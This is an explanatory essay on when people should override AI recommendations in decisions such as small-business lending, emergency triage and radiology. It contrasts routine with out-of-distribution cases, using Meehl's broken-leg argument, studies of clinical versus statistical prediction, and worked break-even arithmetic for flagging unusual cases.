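# Routine and unusual cases in AI-assisted decisions, and how to design human override

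## Routine and unusual cases in one stream of decisions

In AI-assisted decision-making, a person sees a model's recommendation before deciding a case and has the authority to reject it. Loan officers, radiologists and child-welfare hotline screeners work this way. The model is usually a statistical predictor fitted to past cases. It tends to be reliable on new cases that resemble those, as most do, but it may fail on the few that don't. Routine and unusual cases arrive in the same queue, usually without labels to distinguish them.

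A loan officer at a small-business lender might work through 50 applications in a day, each opening with the AI's recommendation on whether to approve the loan and on what terms. *The value of Man in AI and Man*, a field study of small-business lending, describes a lender that works this way. Human experts made its decisions from 2016 to 2020, and an AI alone made them from 2021 to mid-2023. Since then, its loan officers have made the decisions, but they see the AI's recommendation on approval, amount, interest rate and term, and may approve a loan that the AI would have rejected. The lender made the change partly in response to a government cap on interest rates, and partly to reach clients for whom "soft information", which does not fit into a form field, may matter more.

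Suppose that 45 of the officer's 50 applications are *routine cases*, meaning that they resemble the cases the AI was trained on and the AI has every decisive fact about them. In one, a bakery with six years of accounts wants a loan for a second oven, and the lender has thousands of such loans on its books. The other five are *unusual cases*, because they differ from the training cases or the AI lacks a decisive fact about them. For example, a builder with a very poor cash-flow record has just explained by telephone that one customer paid him eight months late and has now settled in full. The officer has that fact and the AI does not, so it is *private information*. *Prevalence* is the share of cases of a given kind. Unusual cases have a prevalence of 10% on this day, which is higher than on a typical day.

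An *override* is any decision by a person to reject, change, reverse or stop what the AI recommends or does, such as the officer approving the builder's loan against the AI's advice. *Reliance* is how far the officer's decisions follow the AI's recommendations, and *overreliance* is following them when they are wrong. The lender hopes for *complementary performance*, a better result than either the officer or the AI would achieve alone. The lender can also use a *flag*, an automatic signal that a case may be unusual. A flag on the bakery's routine application would be a *false alarm*. Another option is *deferral*, in which the system decides most applications itself and hands the others to a person.

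### Why a test on past data shows a model at its best

The lender's AI is a model fitted to a file of old loans. For each loan, the file records some inputs (the owner's age, years of trading, turnover, debts, late payments) and whether the borrower repaid or defaulted. Software adjusts the numbers inside the model until its predicted probabilities of default match the recorded outcomes as closely as possible. The model can then turn any set of inputs into a probability, and the lender sets a cutoff above which the AI recommends rejection. Fitting doesn't require the model to capture why businesses fail. Its predictions carry over to a new applicant to the extent that the file contains similar borrowers in a similar economy.

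Developers normally check such a rule by shuffling the file, fitting the model on one part and testing it on the rest. *Understanding the Effect of Out-of-distribution Examples and Interactive Explanations* (Liu, Lai and Tan, 2021) calls this a best-case scenario for AI, because shuffling guarantees that the test cases come from the same population as the training cases. Test cases from that population are called *in-distribution*, and those from a different one *out-of-distribution*. To create out-of-distribution cases, Liu and colleagues trained a model to predict whether defendants would violate the terms of their pretrial release, leaving everyone under 25 out of the training data. The model's accuracy was about 10% lower for defendants under 25 than for older ones.

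Shuffling also removes the time gap between training and test cases. A loan from March 2019 in the test set may be scored by a model trained on loans from February and April, but a model scoring tomorrow's application has seen only earlier loans. The resulting overestimate of a model's performance varies in size. In online advertising, *How Much Fresh Data Should CTR Recalibration Use?* (2026) compared random splits with tests on later data for three models that predict clicks. In one comparison, the random split raised the AUC, a measure of how well a model ranks clicks above non-clicks, by about 0.014. It also shrank the apparent gap between predicted and observed click rates to between 55% and 74% of the gap on later data, though across repeated runs this held robustly for only one of the three models. With a different starting date, the AUC advantage almost disappeared. A random split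 can also mislead a buyer who is choosing between models. In *TabReD* (2024), a comparison on several tabular datasets, the lead of the popular method XGBoost narrowed when the test cases came from a later period.

Credit models can still rank borrowers well after the training period. The three default models in *A Functional Representation of Credit Behavior for Probability of Default Modeling* (2026) ranked later borrowers only somewhat less well than borrowers from the training period. *A Decision-Support Audit Protocol for Supervision Drift in Proxy-Labeled Credit-Risk Prediction* (2026) found no loss of ranking over time, but the predicted probabilities got worse, in a pattern consistent with a change in the overall default rate. This can hurt a lender with a fixed cutoff, because the AI can rank applicants correctly while understating how many will default, and then recommend too many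 approvals.

In *Modeling and Controlling Deployment Reliability under Temporal Distribution Shift*, which uses data on 1.35 million loans from 2007 to 2018, Rahman and Tabassum (2026) give four reasons to expect such movement in credit: economic cycles, new regulation, demographic change, and feedback from the model's own decisions, since a lender that stops lending to a group also stops learning how that group repays. Using a model in a new place can affect it as much as the passage of time. *Explainability and Trust in Deep Learning for Cancer Imaging* cites a review of 86 radiology algorithms in which 81% were less accurate on external data, nearly a quarter of them with a drop in AUC of 0.1 or more. In *Human-AI Collaboration via Conditional Delegation*, Lai, Carton and colleagues (2022) describe deploying a model that detects toxic comments in a Reddit community, where the moderators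 asked them to shut it down because it reported too many harmless comments.

No test on the old data can show how large these losses could get. *Causality matters in medical imaging* points out that performance on new cases can be arbitrarily poor if one assumes nothing about how they differ from the old ones.

### Five ways for a case to be unusual

The officer's five unusual applications differ in what is wrong with them, and also in whether any software could tell from the inputs.

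| What makes the case unusual | The application | Can software detect it from the inputs? |
|---|---|---|
| A value or combination outside the training range | The founder is 22; every past borrower was at least 25 | Yes |
| A rare group, thinly represented in training | A commercial beekeeper, one of 20 the lender has ever had | Largely, if the inputs record the group |
| A decisive fact missing from the inputs | The builder whose late-paying customer has settled | No |
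| A changed relation between inputs and outcome | A café beside a factory that has just announced its closure | No, unless the inputs change as well |
| A faulty input or score | A shop whose credit score came out 25 points too low | Only if the value looks odd or another record contradicts it |

A fitted rule produces a number for the 22-year-old just as it does for anyone else. A simple linear model extends the slope it found among older borrowers, which may or may not hold at that age. Unusual combinations are less obvious. High turnover and a blank borrowing history are each common, but the file may contain no business with both. Software can detect either kind of case by comparing it with the stored training inputs, without knowing whether the loan is eventually repaid. (A separate section covers the methods.) The comparison shows only that the case is unusual, and the recommendation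 may still be right. For example, the models of Liu and colleagues still beat chance on defendants younger than any in their training data. How far to distrust the recommendation is harder to estimate because, as Gao, Saar-Tsechansky and colleagues (2023) observe in *Learning Complementary Policies for Human-AI Teams*, the historical data contain so few such cases.

The beekeeper's inputs all lie within the usual range, but there are few precedents. If 2 of 20 past beekeepers defaulted, the estimated default rate is 10%, with a standard error of about 7 percentage points. With 2,000 defaults among 20,000 bakeries, the rate is the same but the standard error is 0.2 points. Software can count precedents and report the uncertainty if the form has an entry for beekeepers. If it offers only "agriculture", beekeepers are grouped with dairy farms. An officer who knows the trade can help here. *Unequal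 Uncertainty* (2025), an analysis of discrimination in AI-assisted decisions, considers overrides that grant a loan after an uncertain negative prediction the most promising kind for under-represented applicants. It also warns that an officer who turns down an applicant with a favourable prediction may be acting on outside information or, equally, on prejudice; the record of the decision looks the same either way.

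No amount of counting helps with the builder. In the formal terms of *Auditing for Human Expertise* (2023), the expert observes both X, here the application file, and U, here the telephone call, while the algorithm receives only X. If a second builder had an identical file but his customer never paid, any rule that depends on X alone would have to give the two men the same score, and neither file would look odd. The psychologist Paul Meehl's broken-leg example, discussed in the next section, has the same structure. In real lending, U is quite ordinary. *The value of Man in AI and Man*, the study of the small-business lender, sorted the loan officers' written comments into kinds of soft information, including business prospects, family support, referrals, and explanations of lawsuits or cash-flow trouble.

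Identical files are rare, so Alur, Raghavan and Shah (2024), in *Human Expertise in Algorithmic Prediction*, work with groups of cases that merely "look the same" to a class of models. A group S counts as α-indistinguishable if, for every model f in the class,

|Cov(f(X), Y | X ∈ S)| ≤ α,

where Y is the outcome and α is a small number. Within such a group, no model's predictions have more than a weak relation to who defaults. If the officer's predictions do have one, the officer is contributing something that the models cannot. It might be private information. It might also be a better use of the same file, if the class of models is too simple to capture the pattern. The test needs a record of past human judgments and outcomes, and with one it can identify in advance the groups of cases in which people tend to add something, though it cannot supply the missing fact in any single case. On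 a task of diagnosing collapsed lungs from X-rays, those groups made up nearly 30% of the patients.

The café's file is accurate and complete, and a month ago the AI's recommendation would have been sound, but the factory's closure has changed what the file implies about the risk of default. The joint distribution of inputs and outcomes factors as P(X, Y) = P(X) · P(Y | X). The closure alters P(Y | X), the probability of default given the inputs, but may leave P(X) exactly as it was. *Flexible and Efficient Drift Detection without Labels* (2025) explains that without outcomes, a monitor can detect only changes that also show in P(X). *Developing medical imaging AI for emerging infectious diseases* gives a medical example: a model that learned COVID-19 mortality from patients before vaccination would dangerously overestimate the risk of death afterwards.

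Outcomes eventually reveal the change, but loans take months or years to go bad. In a simulation in *A Survey on Semi-Supervised Learning for Delayed Partially Labelled Data Streams* (2021), late outcomes prolonged the periods when accuracy on a balanced two-way choice was below 50%, worse than a coin toss. The officer who reads the local paper learns of the change the same day, but she still doesn't know how many more cafés will default, and every other business on the street has become unusual at the same time.

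Faulty scores are the least unusual of the five. In an order against the credit bureau Equifax, the US consumer-finance regulator CFPB (2025) described a coding change of 17 March 2022 that made some scoring models calculate date-based inputs from a fixed date instead of the current one. The error lasted until 8 April. Equifax calculated that over 600,000 people received scores at least 10 points too low, including 139,000 whose scores were at least 25 points too low. A score 25 points too low is still an ordinary score, so a check for values outside the training range would usually miss it.

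The same goes for an input wrongly recorded as zero. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) studied Allegheny County's child-welfare hotline, where faulty database queries returned zeros for some inputs to a risk score. Most of the displayed scores were still right or nearly so. Recalculating the inputs afterwards made it possible to measure the fault. The call workers had no such recalculation, but the administrative records and what the caller had told them gave them some independent evidence for checking a score.

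### What an average conceals

As an invented example, suppose the officer handles 1,000 applications over twenty such days, and the lender can find out how every loan would have turned out, including the ones it refused. The AI is right on 90% of the 900 routine applications and 50% of the 100 unusual ones. Its overall accuracy is therefore 86%, the same as if it were right on 86% of each kind. If its accuracy on unusual cases fell from 50% to 30%, the overall figure would drop by only two points. A random-split test would probably have shown accuracy near 90%, because a shuffled file of old loans contains few such unusual cases.

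Now suppose that the officer, working alone, is right on 80% of routine cases and 70% of unusual ones. If she always follows the AI, the lender gets 860 correct decisions. If she always uses her own judgment, it gets 790, and if she does so on a random half of the cases, it gets 825. Distrusting the AI equally on all cases therefore lowers the total, and no uniform level of trust gets more than 860. If she instead follows the AI on routine cases and her own judgment on unusual ones, the total is 880, which is complementary performance because it is higher than either achieves alone.

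The best uniform habit also depends on the share p of unusual cases. The AI's accuracy is 0.90 − 0.40p and the officer's is 0.80 − 0.10p, so the two are equal when p is one third. If the factory's closure pushed the share to 40%, the officer who had rightly learned to trust the AI would be slightly more accurate ignoring it.

All this arithmetic assumes that the officer is the better judge of unusual cases, which may not hold. In a randomized experiment in car lending, *Rise of the Machines* found that human underwriters matched the algorithm on simple, low-risk loans but did much worse than it on risky and complex ones. A complex loan isn't necessarily unusual in the sense used here, because the training data may contain many like it. But an officer may well mistake a complex case for an unusual one, and so override the AI on the kinds of cases its training data covers best.

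## When an override improves the decision

The psychologist Paul Meehl's 1957 paper, *When Shall We Use Our Heads Instead of the Formula?*, is about when clinicians should overrule a statistical formula. In its best-known example, a sociologist's equation gives a professor a 90% chance of going to the cinema tonight. Anyone who then learns from the family doctor that the professor has just broken his leg should reject that estimate. The equation doesn't account for broken legs because they are so rare that the sociologist's sample didn't include one.

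Meehl did not think that just any striking fact would do. He gave four properties that make the leg a safe reason to overrule the equation:

- It is an objective fact, which anyone can check.
- Its link to staying at home is almost perfect and rests on a huge number of cases.
- It hardly interacts with the other inputs, since a broken leg keeps shy and sociable professors at home alike.
- The inference from it needs no doubtful theory.

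The case of the builder whose customer paid him eight months late has some of these features. The loan officer can check the payment against a bank statement in a few minutes, and it is easy to see how one late invoice ruins a cash-flow record. But the payment is less clearly linked to whether he will repay the loan. Many builders whose customers pay on time still default, and if this one has other debts, the settled invoice may change little. The loan officer has a decent reason to override the AI, but a weaker one than in the broken-leg case.

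Meehl was strict because of the evidence. He counted 27 studies that had compared clinicians' predictions with statistical ones, on outcomes such as academic success and parole violation. The statistical method was clearly better in 17 and about equal in the other 10. He wrote that clinicians would mostly have to use their heads anyway, because no formula exists for most questions. When a formula does exist and clinicians disagree with it, he thought they should overrule it if the situation is as clear as a broken leg, and otherwise "very, very seldom".

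He also proposed a way to test whether that was too strict. Clinicians could record how confident they were in each prediction, which would show how often they were right when they confidently disagreed with the formula. The count is easy to interpret for a yes-or-no outcome, because exactly one of the two is right whenever they disagree. If both kinds of error are equally bad, overriding improves decisions when the clinician is right in more than half of the disagreements. How often she is right when she agrees with the formula doesn't matter. *The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making* (Recht, 2025) quotes the end of Meehl's 1954 book on the subject, where Meehl similarly says that when a clinician insists a case is different, the only rational reply is to look up how often she has been right when she felt that way.

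### What the comparisons found

Recht reports two later meta-analyses with results much like Meehl's. In the one from 2000, which covered 136 predictions, mechanical methods were at least about five percentage points more accurate than clinicians in 46% of them, the two were within about five points of each other in 48%, and clinicians were substantially better in fewer than 6%. The other, from 2006, covered 48 predictions and favoured statistical methods in 52% and clinicians in 10%. *Statistical Prediction versus Clinical Prediction* (Dawes, Faust and Meehl, 1993) describes an older study that is close to the small-business lender's work. Bank loan officers used financial data on 60 firms to predict which 30 would go bankrupt within three years. They were right 74% of the time, and a formula was right 82%.

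Many of these studies gave the clinician and the formula the same data, so the clinician could not have known about a broken leg that the formula missed. Dawes and colleagues therefore separate the comparisons by what information each had. The formula won every comparison when both had the same information, and it usually won even when the clinician had extra information. In Pennsylvania, for example, parole interviewers met each inmate and then rated his prospects, but none of their ratings had a correlation above 0.06 with his behavior over the next year. A formula using only the type of offence, the number of convictions and recent violations of prison rules had a correlation of 0.22, which is also weak.

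The exceptions were mostly medical. In one, a critical-care specialist who had examined the patients predicted better than APACHE-II, a scoring system for intensive care. He may have noticed signs that the system didn't record. But a later version, APACHE-III, predicted survival to discharge better than doctors did. Such extra information gives people an advantage only until someone adds it to the system's inputs. Rare facts of the broken-leg kind are harder to add, because each occurs too seldom for anyone to estimate its weight.

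An override is a slightly different task, since the person sees the formula's answer and may change it. Dawes and colleagues found only a few tests of this, and in those the people did worse than the formula alone. In one, the experimenters asked participants which of two baseball players had won an award and told them, correctly, that the player from the higher-placed team had won 70% of the time. Always following that rule would have given 14 correct answers. The average participant got fewer, and those who knew a lot about baseball did worse than those who didn't, apparently because they used the rule less often.

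*Clinical Versus Actuarial Judgment* (1989) concludes that clinicians who are free to override a formula find too many exceptions, so their wrong corrections outnumber their right ones. It suggests that clinicians who overrode more sparingly might beat the formula, but says that nobody had properly tested this.

A fact can be missing from the file without being a reason to override. When Dawes was helping to select psychology students at the University of Oregon, he used a formula based on grades and test scores to screen out weak applicants. He told his colleagues that they would see only those who passed, but he secretly also sent them any applicant below the cutoff who had a particular strength that the scores missed. Nobody noticed, and the committee rated none of them highly enough to have a chance of admission. For each one, someone above the cutoff had a comparable strength. A lender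 with a fixed sum to lend faces the same problem with the builder, because applicants the AI already favours may also have good explanations that nobody has asked for.

### Why averages favour the formula

Recht argues that the formula wins almost by definition once everyone agrees to judge predictions by their average score. Suppose 100 loan applicants have identical files and 10 of them will default. Score each prediction by the squared gap between the predicted probability p and the outcome y, which is 1 for a default and 0 for repayment. This is the Brier score, on which lower is better. If r is the group's default rate, a single prediction p for everyone in the group gets an average score of

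r(1 − p)² + (1 − r)p².

The best p is r, here 10%, which scores 0.09. An officer who predicts 5% for half of the borrowers and 15% for the other half, without knowing who will default, scores 0.0925, which is worse. The best prediction may differ under other scoring rules, but it always depends on r alone, and the way to estimate r is to count past cases. Recht uses the term *metrical determinism* to mean that the choice of metric settles which procedure is best.

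The proof assumes that people with identical files must get identical predictions, but an officer with private information can tell some of them apart. Suppose she has learned something by telephone about 10 of the 100 applicants, and that 55% of those 10 will default, against 5% of the other 90. If she predicts 55% and 5%, her average score falls to about 0.068, which is much better than any formula can do with the file alone. Judging by averages is therefore fair to an officer who really can tell the applicants apart, though one who wrongly thinks she can will score poorly.

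### The break-even rule for flagged cases

The lender may not want to rely on the officer's sense of what is unusual. It could instead let a flag pick out cases for her and leave the rest to the AI. Whether that improves the decisions depends on five quantities. Let q be the share of unusual cases, s the share of them that the flag catches, and f the false-alarm rate, which is the share of routine cases on which the flag goes off. G is the person's advantage over the AI on unusual cases, and L is her disadvantage on routine ones. Compared with letting the AI decide everything, each case gains q·s·G on average from the correct flags and loses (1 − q)·f·L to the false alarms. Handing over the flagged cases pays when

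q·s·G > (1 − q)·f·L.

In an invented example, 5% of 1,000 cases are unusual. The AI is right on 95% of routine cases and 60% of unusual ones. The person is right on 85% of routine cases and 75% of unusual ones. The person's advantage on unusual cases (G) is therefore 15 percentage points, and the AI's advantage on routine cases (L) is 10. The flag catches 80% of the unusual cases.

| Who decides | Correct, of 950 routine | Correct, of 50 unusual | Total correct |
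|---|---|---|---|
| The AI decides everything | 902.5 | 30 | 932.5 |
| The person decides everything | 807.5 | 37.5 | 845 |
| The AI decides every routine case, the person every unusual one | 902.5 | 37.5 | 940 |
| The person decides 40 unusual cases and 60 false alarms, the AI the rest | 896.5 | 36 | 932.5 |

Dividing the cases perfectly between the AI and the person raises accuracy only from 93.25% to 94%, because few cases are unusual. The flag catches 40 of the 50 unusual cases, and the person gets six more of those right than the AI would have. Each false alarm loses an average of 0.1 correct decisions, so 60 false alarms, a rate of about 6.3%, cancel the gain. At that rate, 40 of the 100 flags are correct.

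The 40% threshold also follows from rearranging the rule: the share of flags that are correct must exceed L/(G + L), here 10/25. This threshold is the same whatever the prevalence of unusual cases, but prevalence affects how hard it is to meet. If only 1% of cases were unusual, the same flag would catch eight of the ten unusual cases, for a gain of 1.2 correct decisions, and 12 false alarms among the 990 routine cases would cancel that gain. The flag's false-alarm rate would therefore have to stay below about 1.2%. If 20% of cases were unusual, the limit would be 30%.

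A flag can improve decisions only if G is positive. If people also do worse than the AI on unusual cases, as the car-loan underwriters did on complex loans, even a perfectly accurate flag won't help. G and L should also be estimated from the cases the flag picks. The flag may catch unusual cases that nobody can judge well, which would make G smaller than the person's average suggests. Its false alarms may fall on routine cases where the AI is less reliable than usual, which would make L smaller too. A later section covers how to divide cases when a system learns such differences from data.

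### Review costs and unequal errors

A person's time costs money on every flag, correct or not. If a review costs c and a wrong decision costs V, the rule becomes

q·s·(G − c/V) > (1 − q)·f·(L + c/V).

Suppose a review costs $20 and a wrong decision costs $1,000. The advantage of human review on unusual cases then shrinks from 15 points to 13, and its disadvantage on routine cases grows from 10 to 12. To break even, the flag can raise at most about 43 false alarms instead of 60, and at least 48% of its flags must be correct. If a review costs $150, even a flag with no false alarms only breaks even.

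Differences in how much harm errors do can have the opposite effect. If a mistake on an unusual case does five times as much harm as one on a routine case, G counts as 75 points. If reviews are free, the flag can then go off on 300 of the 950 routine cases before it does more harm than good, and fewer than one flag in eight has to be correct. A lender in this position would be right to accept many unnecessary reviews and lower overall accuracy.

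In hospital triage, decisions that are correct more often can still lead to more harm. In *Integrating Expert Judgment and Algorithmic Decision Making*, Alur, Laine and colleagues (2024) studied 3,617 emergency patients with gastrointestinal bleeding. They counted a decision to hospitalise as correct if the patient then needed an urgent procedure to stop the bleeding, died within 30 days, or came back to hospital within 30 days of an early discharge. About 42% of patients had such an outcome. The physicians' decisions were correct for 55% of patients. A simple rule that admits everyone with more than 7 points on the Glasgow-Blatchford score, a standard risk score, was correct for 79%.

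The physicians caught 99% of the patients who needed the hospital, and the rule caught 73%. In every 1,000 patients, the physicians would admit about 350 more people unnecessarily than the rule and miss about 110 fewer who needed the hospital. Their decisions are better if missing a patient is worse than about three unnecessary admissions, which seems safe to assume for internal bleeding. This doesn't show that physicians are better than the score, because a hospital can also lower the rule's cutoff. Admitting everyone with more than 1 point catches 98% of the patients who need the hospital and is correct for 60% of all patients. Before crediting people with good judgment about severe harm, an evaluator should set the cutoff to reflect how much worse a missed patient is than an unnecessary admission, and then compare the physicians with the rule.

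### Can a person tell apart cases that look identical to the algorithm?

The break-even rule assumes that the person's advantage is already known. To find where a loan officer has an advantage, a lender could test whether she can tell who will default among applicants with identical files, but real data contain too few identical files. Even with the Glasgow-Blatchford score, which has only nine inputs with a few possible values each, 2,893 of the bleeding patients fell into 669 different combinations, most of which contained only a few people.

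The test in *Human Expertise in Algorithmic Prediction*, by Alur and colleagues, gets round this with the groups defined in the previous section, in which the cases need only "look the same" to every model in some chosen class. It works in three steps:

1. Divide past cases into such groups.
2. Within each group, measure the covariance between the person's predictions, Ŷ, and the actual outcomes, Y.
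3. Where the covariance isn't zero, fit a simple line that predicts Y from Ŷ, and use it for new cases in that group.

They prove that within a group, the line's average squared error is lower than that of any model in the class by at least

4·Cov(Y, Ŷ)² − 2α,

where α is the small tolerance in the definition of the groups. If the person's predictions have no relation to the outcome, the line is flat and the method ignores her. She doesn't have to be better than the algorithm overall. In one of their experiments, people looked at photographs of groups that had tried to get out of an "escape room" and guessed whether each group had succeeded. The best-performing set of participants was right 67.3% of the time and the algorithm 72.2%, but the participants' guesses still carried information within every group of photographs that looked alike to the models.

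A person's judgment can carry information and still not be reliable enough to justify an override, as the X-ray experiment in the same paper shows. Eight algorithms and three radiologists assessed 500 chest X-rays for signs of a collapsed lung, and the majority vote of five other radiologists served as the correct answer. All eight algorithms found a collapse on 148 of the X-rays. The published error rates imply that they were right on 106 of these and wrong on 42. The next table shows what would have happened if each radiologist had overridden the algorithms at every disagreement.

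| Radiologist | False positives corrected, of 42 | Real collapses rejected, of 106 | Net change in correct diagnoses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18 | 17 | +1 |
| 2 | 20 | 29 | −9 |
| 3 | 8 | 7 | +1 |

All three radiologists could partly tell apart X-rays that the algorithms treated alike. Letting them override the algorithms would have gained one correct diagnosis for each of two radiologists and lost nine for the third. Their opinions are more useful as evidence about a patient's risk. Among these 148 patients, the risk of a collapse was 72%. It was 49% when the first radiologist saw no collapse and 79% when she saw one. A drop to 49% is enough to change the decision if treating a healthy patient is worse than missing a collapse, and enough to justify another test if it isn't. The radiologists had no information beyond the X-ray, so they were reading the same image differently from the algorithms.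 A doctor who had also examined the patient might add more.

The triage study gave a similar result. Alur and colleagues grouped the bleeding patients into seven sets that simple decision trees could not divide further, and the physicians' decisions were still related to the outcomes within those sets. Yet adding those decisions to the predictions reduced the average squared error only from 0.144 to 0.136, which was not statistically significant. The gain was clearer under a policy that left the decision to physicians in one set of patients and automated the other 86% of decisions. This policy caught 97.4% of the patients in danger, compared with 99.7% for the physicians alone, and cut the share of other patients admitted from 77% to 54%. With 42% of patients in danger, it spares about 14 people an unnecessary stay for each additional patient in danger it misses. Whether that trade is acceptable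 is a medical and moral question.

The test also cannot help when conditions have changed, because it assumes that new cases come from the same population as the old ones. It would not reflect the value of the officer's knowledge that the factory next to the café is about to close. It also cannot cover applicants whom the lender refused, because nobody learns whether they would have repaid.

### The case for discretion and the case against it

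The strongest reason to let people override is that some of them know things the algorithm doesn't. The review *Man and machine* (2026) describes a study of 62 judges, some of whom outperformed an algorithm's recommendations. When the researchers gave a model additional details from the case reports, such as homelessness and aggravating circumstances, it became better at predicting those judges' decisions and worse at predicting the others'. The better judges were apparently picking out the relevant details. However, the sample is small, and the other judges also had access to additional information but did not outperform the algorithm.

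The main argument against discretion is that people see broken legs too often, and the invented example shows how easily a competent person can do this. Suppose that her errors and the AI's are independent and she overrides it whenever they disagree. They disagree in roughly 198 of 1,000 cases, of which only about 22 are unusual. She is right in two-thirds of the disagreements on unusual cases but in less than a quarter of the other 176, so about 28% of her overrides are correct. She may well remember the successes, some of them impressive. If she instead moves partway towards the AI every time, as people often do with advice, she still treats routine and unusual cases alike.

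One reply is that this is a reason for the officer to override less often, but not to stop altogether. Another is that the evidence against intuition mostly concerns information already in the file. Dawes and colleagues describe a method that splits clinicians' judgments of coded data into three parts: one that a linear formula can reproduce, a consistent remainder, and random noise. Any special insight should appear in the remainder, but studies consistently found it unrelated to accuracy. The officer therefore has good reason to distrust a feeling that comes from rereading the application. The finding has no bearing on the telephone call, because the call was never part of the data.

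Rarity can also be a reason to keep the power to override but seldom use it. In *Budgeting Discretion*, Pokharel, Das and Fowler (2026) model a caseworker who allocates scarce housing by a default rule and has a limited number of overrides. The caseworker does best by using an override whenever the gain is at least the value of saving it for later. With two decisions left and one override, that value is the average gain, counting cases with nothing to gain as zero.

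Suppose that half of all cases offer a gain of $2,000 and the rest offer none. The average gain across all cases is $1,000, so the caseworker should override at the first opportunity. Now suppose that half of all cases offer a gain, but nine times in ten it is $800 and one time in ten it is $12,800. The average is again $1,000, but on the first of her two decisions she should now pass up an $800 gain. She would use the override on that decision one time in 20, instead of one time in two. Multiplying all the sums by ten would not change her choices, because only the shape of the distribution matters. This justifies Meehl's "seldom" without assuming that people are bad judges. But Pokharel and colleagues assume that the caseworker sees the true gain from each override before she decides, which critics of discretion deny.

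When a person judges unusual cases better than the AI, severe potential harm justifies many more reviews because it multiplies the benefit of her advantage, as the earlier arithmetic on unequal errors showed. Defenders of discretion often cite rare, severe harms, such as a child left in danger or a patient sent home bleeding, but these don't justify more reviews if she has no advantage. If she is worse than the AI at spotting the dangerous cases, high stakes are a reason to keep her from overruling its alarms. She could still be allowed to add her own alarms if acting on a false one has only minor consequences.

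An older objection applies to any practice of counting successes. Recht quotes the psychologist Gordon Allport, who wrote in 1942 that if 80% of delinquents from broken homes reoffend, it doesn't follow that a particular delinquent has an 80% chance of reoffending. Allport held that the delinquent is certain either to reoffend or not to, and that his own life determines which. The epidemiologist Bradford Hill replied to arguments of this sort that if every patient were unique, clinicians would have nothing to go on either, because their experience consists of earlier patients. Hill has the stronger argument about prediction. An officer who says that the builder will repay is relying on other builders she has known, and the lender can check how such judgments have turned out.

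Recht defends discretion for different reasons. He points out that statistical rules quickly become outdated, that too much deference to them can erode expertise, and that doctors and judges often weigh benefits that no score includes. The officer might agree with the AI that a young founder has a 20% chance of default and still approve the loan, because she thinks the lender should support people starting out. Counting her correct predictions can't show whether the approval was a mistake, because she never disputed the AI's prediction. She disagrees with the lender about what the loans are for, and she needs the lender's permission to act on her view, however well she judges applicants.

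## How far people rely on AI in routine and in unusual cases

Applying the break-even rule requires measuring how much better a person does than the AI on unusual cases and how much worse she does on routine ones. Most experiments can measure only the second, because their test cases come from the same population as the training data. In many earlier experiments, people became more accurate with an AI's help but would have been more accurate still if they had followed it every time. Liu and colleagues thought the choice of test cases might explain this disappointing result. If people are good at noticing when a model applies a pattern where it doesn't belong, they had little chance to show it in those experiments.

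### Ten routine cases and ten unusual ones

Liu and colleagues set three prediction tasks. In ICPSR, which uses the pretrial data described earlier, participants predicted whether a defendant released before trial would be rearrested or fail to appear in court. In COMPAS, they predicted whether a defendant would reoffend within two years. In BIOS, they read a short online biography and chose the person's profession from psychologist, physician, surgeon, teacher and professor.

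For each task, Liu and colleagues trained a simple linear model on only part of the data: defendants aged 25 or over for ICPSR, defendants 26 or over for COMPAS, and biographies of at least 281 characters for BIOS. The younger defendants and shorter biographies served as unusual cases. In each task, 1,296 crowd workers from Amazon Mechanical Turk each judged ten routine cases and ten unusual ones. Random guessing would be right about half the time on the two tasks about defendants and about a fifth of the time on the biographies.

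Participants first worked through training examples. One group saw two examples and had no help from the AI at any point. The other groups saw five or six, each with the AI's prediction and an explanation. A static explanation used colour to show which facts or words had pushed the prediction one way or the other. An interactive explanation also let participants change a defendant's age or record, or delete words from a biography, and see how the prediction changed. On the 20 test cases, participants with static training had either no help or static help, and those with interactive training had no help, static help or interactive help. Each of the six conditions had 216 people.

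The group without any help gives a measure of people alone, and Liu and colleagues scored the AI on the same cases.

| Task | Kind of case | People alone (% correct) | AI alone (% correct) | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ICPSR | Routine | 60.9 | 68.4 | −7.5 |
| ICPSR | Unusual | 55.9 | 55.0 | +0.9 |
| COMPAS | Routine | 60.0 | 65.5 | −5.5 |
| COMPAS | Unusual | 54.5 | 56.1 | −1.6 |
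| BIOS | Routine | 63.5 | 84.1 | −20.6 |
| BIOS | Unusual | 68.4 | 76.6 | −8.2 |

These accuracies come from linear models that Liu and colleagues chose in 2021, partly because such models are easy to explain. A newer model might do better on any of the tasks. The drop in the AI's accuracy on unusual cases may also be larger than is typical, because Liu and colleagues compared several ways to split the data and several random samples, and kept those on which the model's accuracy fell most.

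The younger defendants were harder for people too. Participants' unaided accuracy fell by 5.0 points in ICPSR and 5.5 in COMPAS. They did better relative to the AI only because its accuracy fell further, by 13.4 and 9.4 points. People's accuracy was higher on the unusual cases only in BIOS.

### What a flag could have gained

The ICPSR figures can be used in the break-even rule. Suppose that 10% of 1,000 defendants are under 25 and a flag catches 90% of them. A person then decides those 90 cases and gets 0.81 more of them right than the AI would. Each false alarm on an older defendant reduces the number of correct decisions by 0.075, so 11 false alarms cancel the gain. For the flag to improve accuracy overall, the false-alarm rate among the 900 older defendants has to stay below about 1.2%, which means that about nine in ten flags have to be correct.

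A flag for age could easily meet that standard, since the defendant's age is in the file. But a perfect flag would add less than one correct decision per 1,000 cases. Even that gain is doubtful, because the 0.9-point advantage was not statistically significant. In COMPAS and BIOS, people did worse than the AI even on unusual cases, so no flag could have helped.

These figures describe people working without the AI. In this experiment, participants who saw the AI's predictions weren't significantly more accurate than the AI either. On routine cases, they were significantly less accurate in every condition of every task. On unusual cases, they were also significantly less accurate in every BIOS condition. They were slightly more accurate than the AI on unusual cases in four of the six ICPSR conditions and in one COMPAS condition, but none of these differences was significant.

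The gap was still smaller on unusual cases in almost every condition, as Liu and colleagues had predicted. That alone doesn't show that people judged the AI any better there. Consider someone who goes against a random share r of the AI's answers to a yes-or-no question. If the AI's accuracy is A, she spoils a correct answer with probability A and repairs a wrong one with probability 1 − A, so her accuracy is below the AI's by

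r(2A − 1).

If r is 20%, she loses 7.4 points on the routine ICPSR cases and only 2.0 on the unusual ones. The gap shrinks by more than five points, even though she has no idea when the AI is wrong, because random disagreement lowers accuracy less when the AI is closer to guessing.

### Agreement and reliance

Liu and colleagues also measured how often participants gave the same answer as the AI. In ICPSR, participants agreed with the AI about 10 percentage points less often on unusual cases. In particular, they agreed with fewer of its wrong predictions, which looks like sensible caution about a model outside its range.

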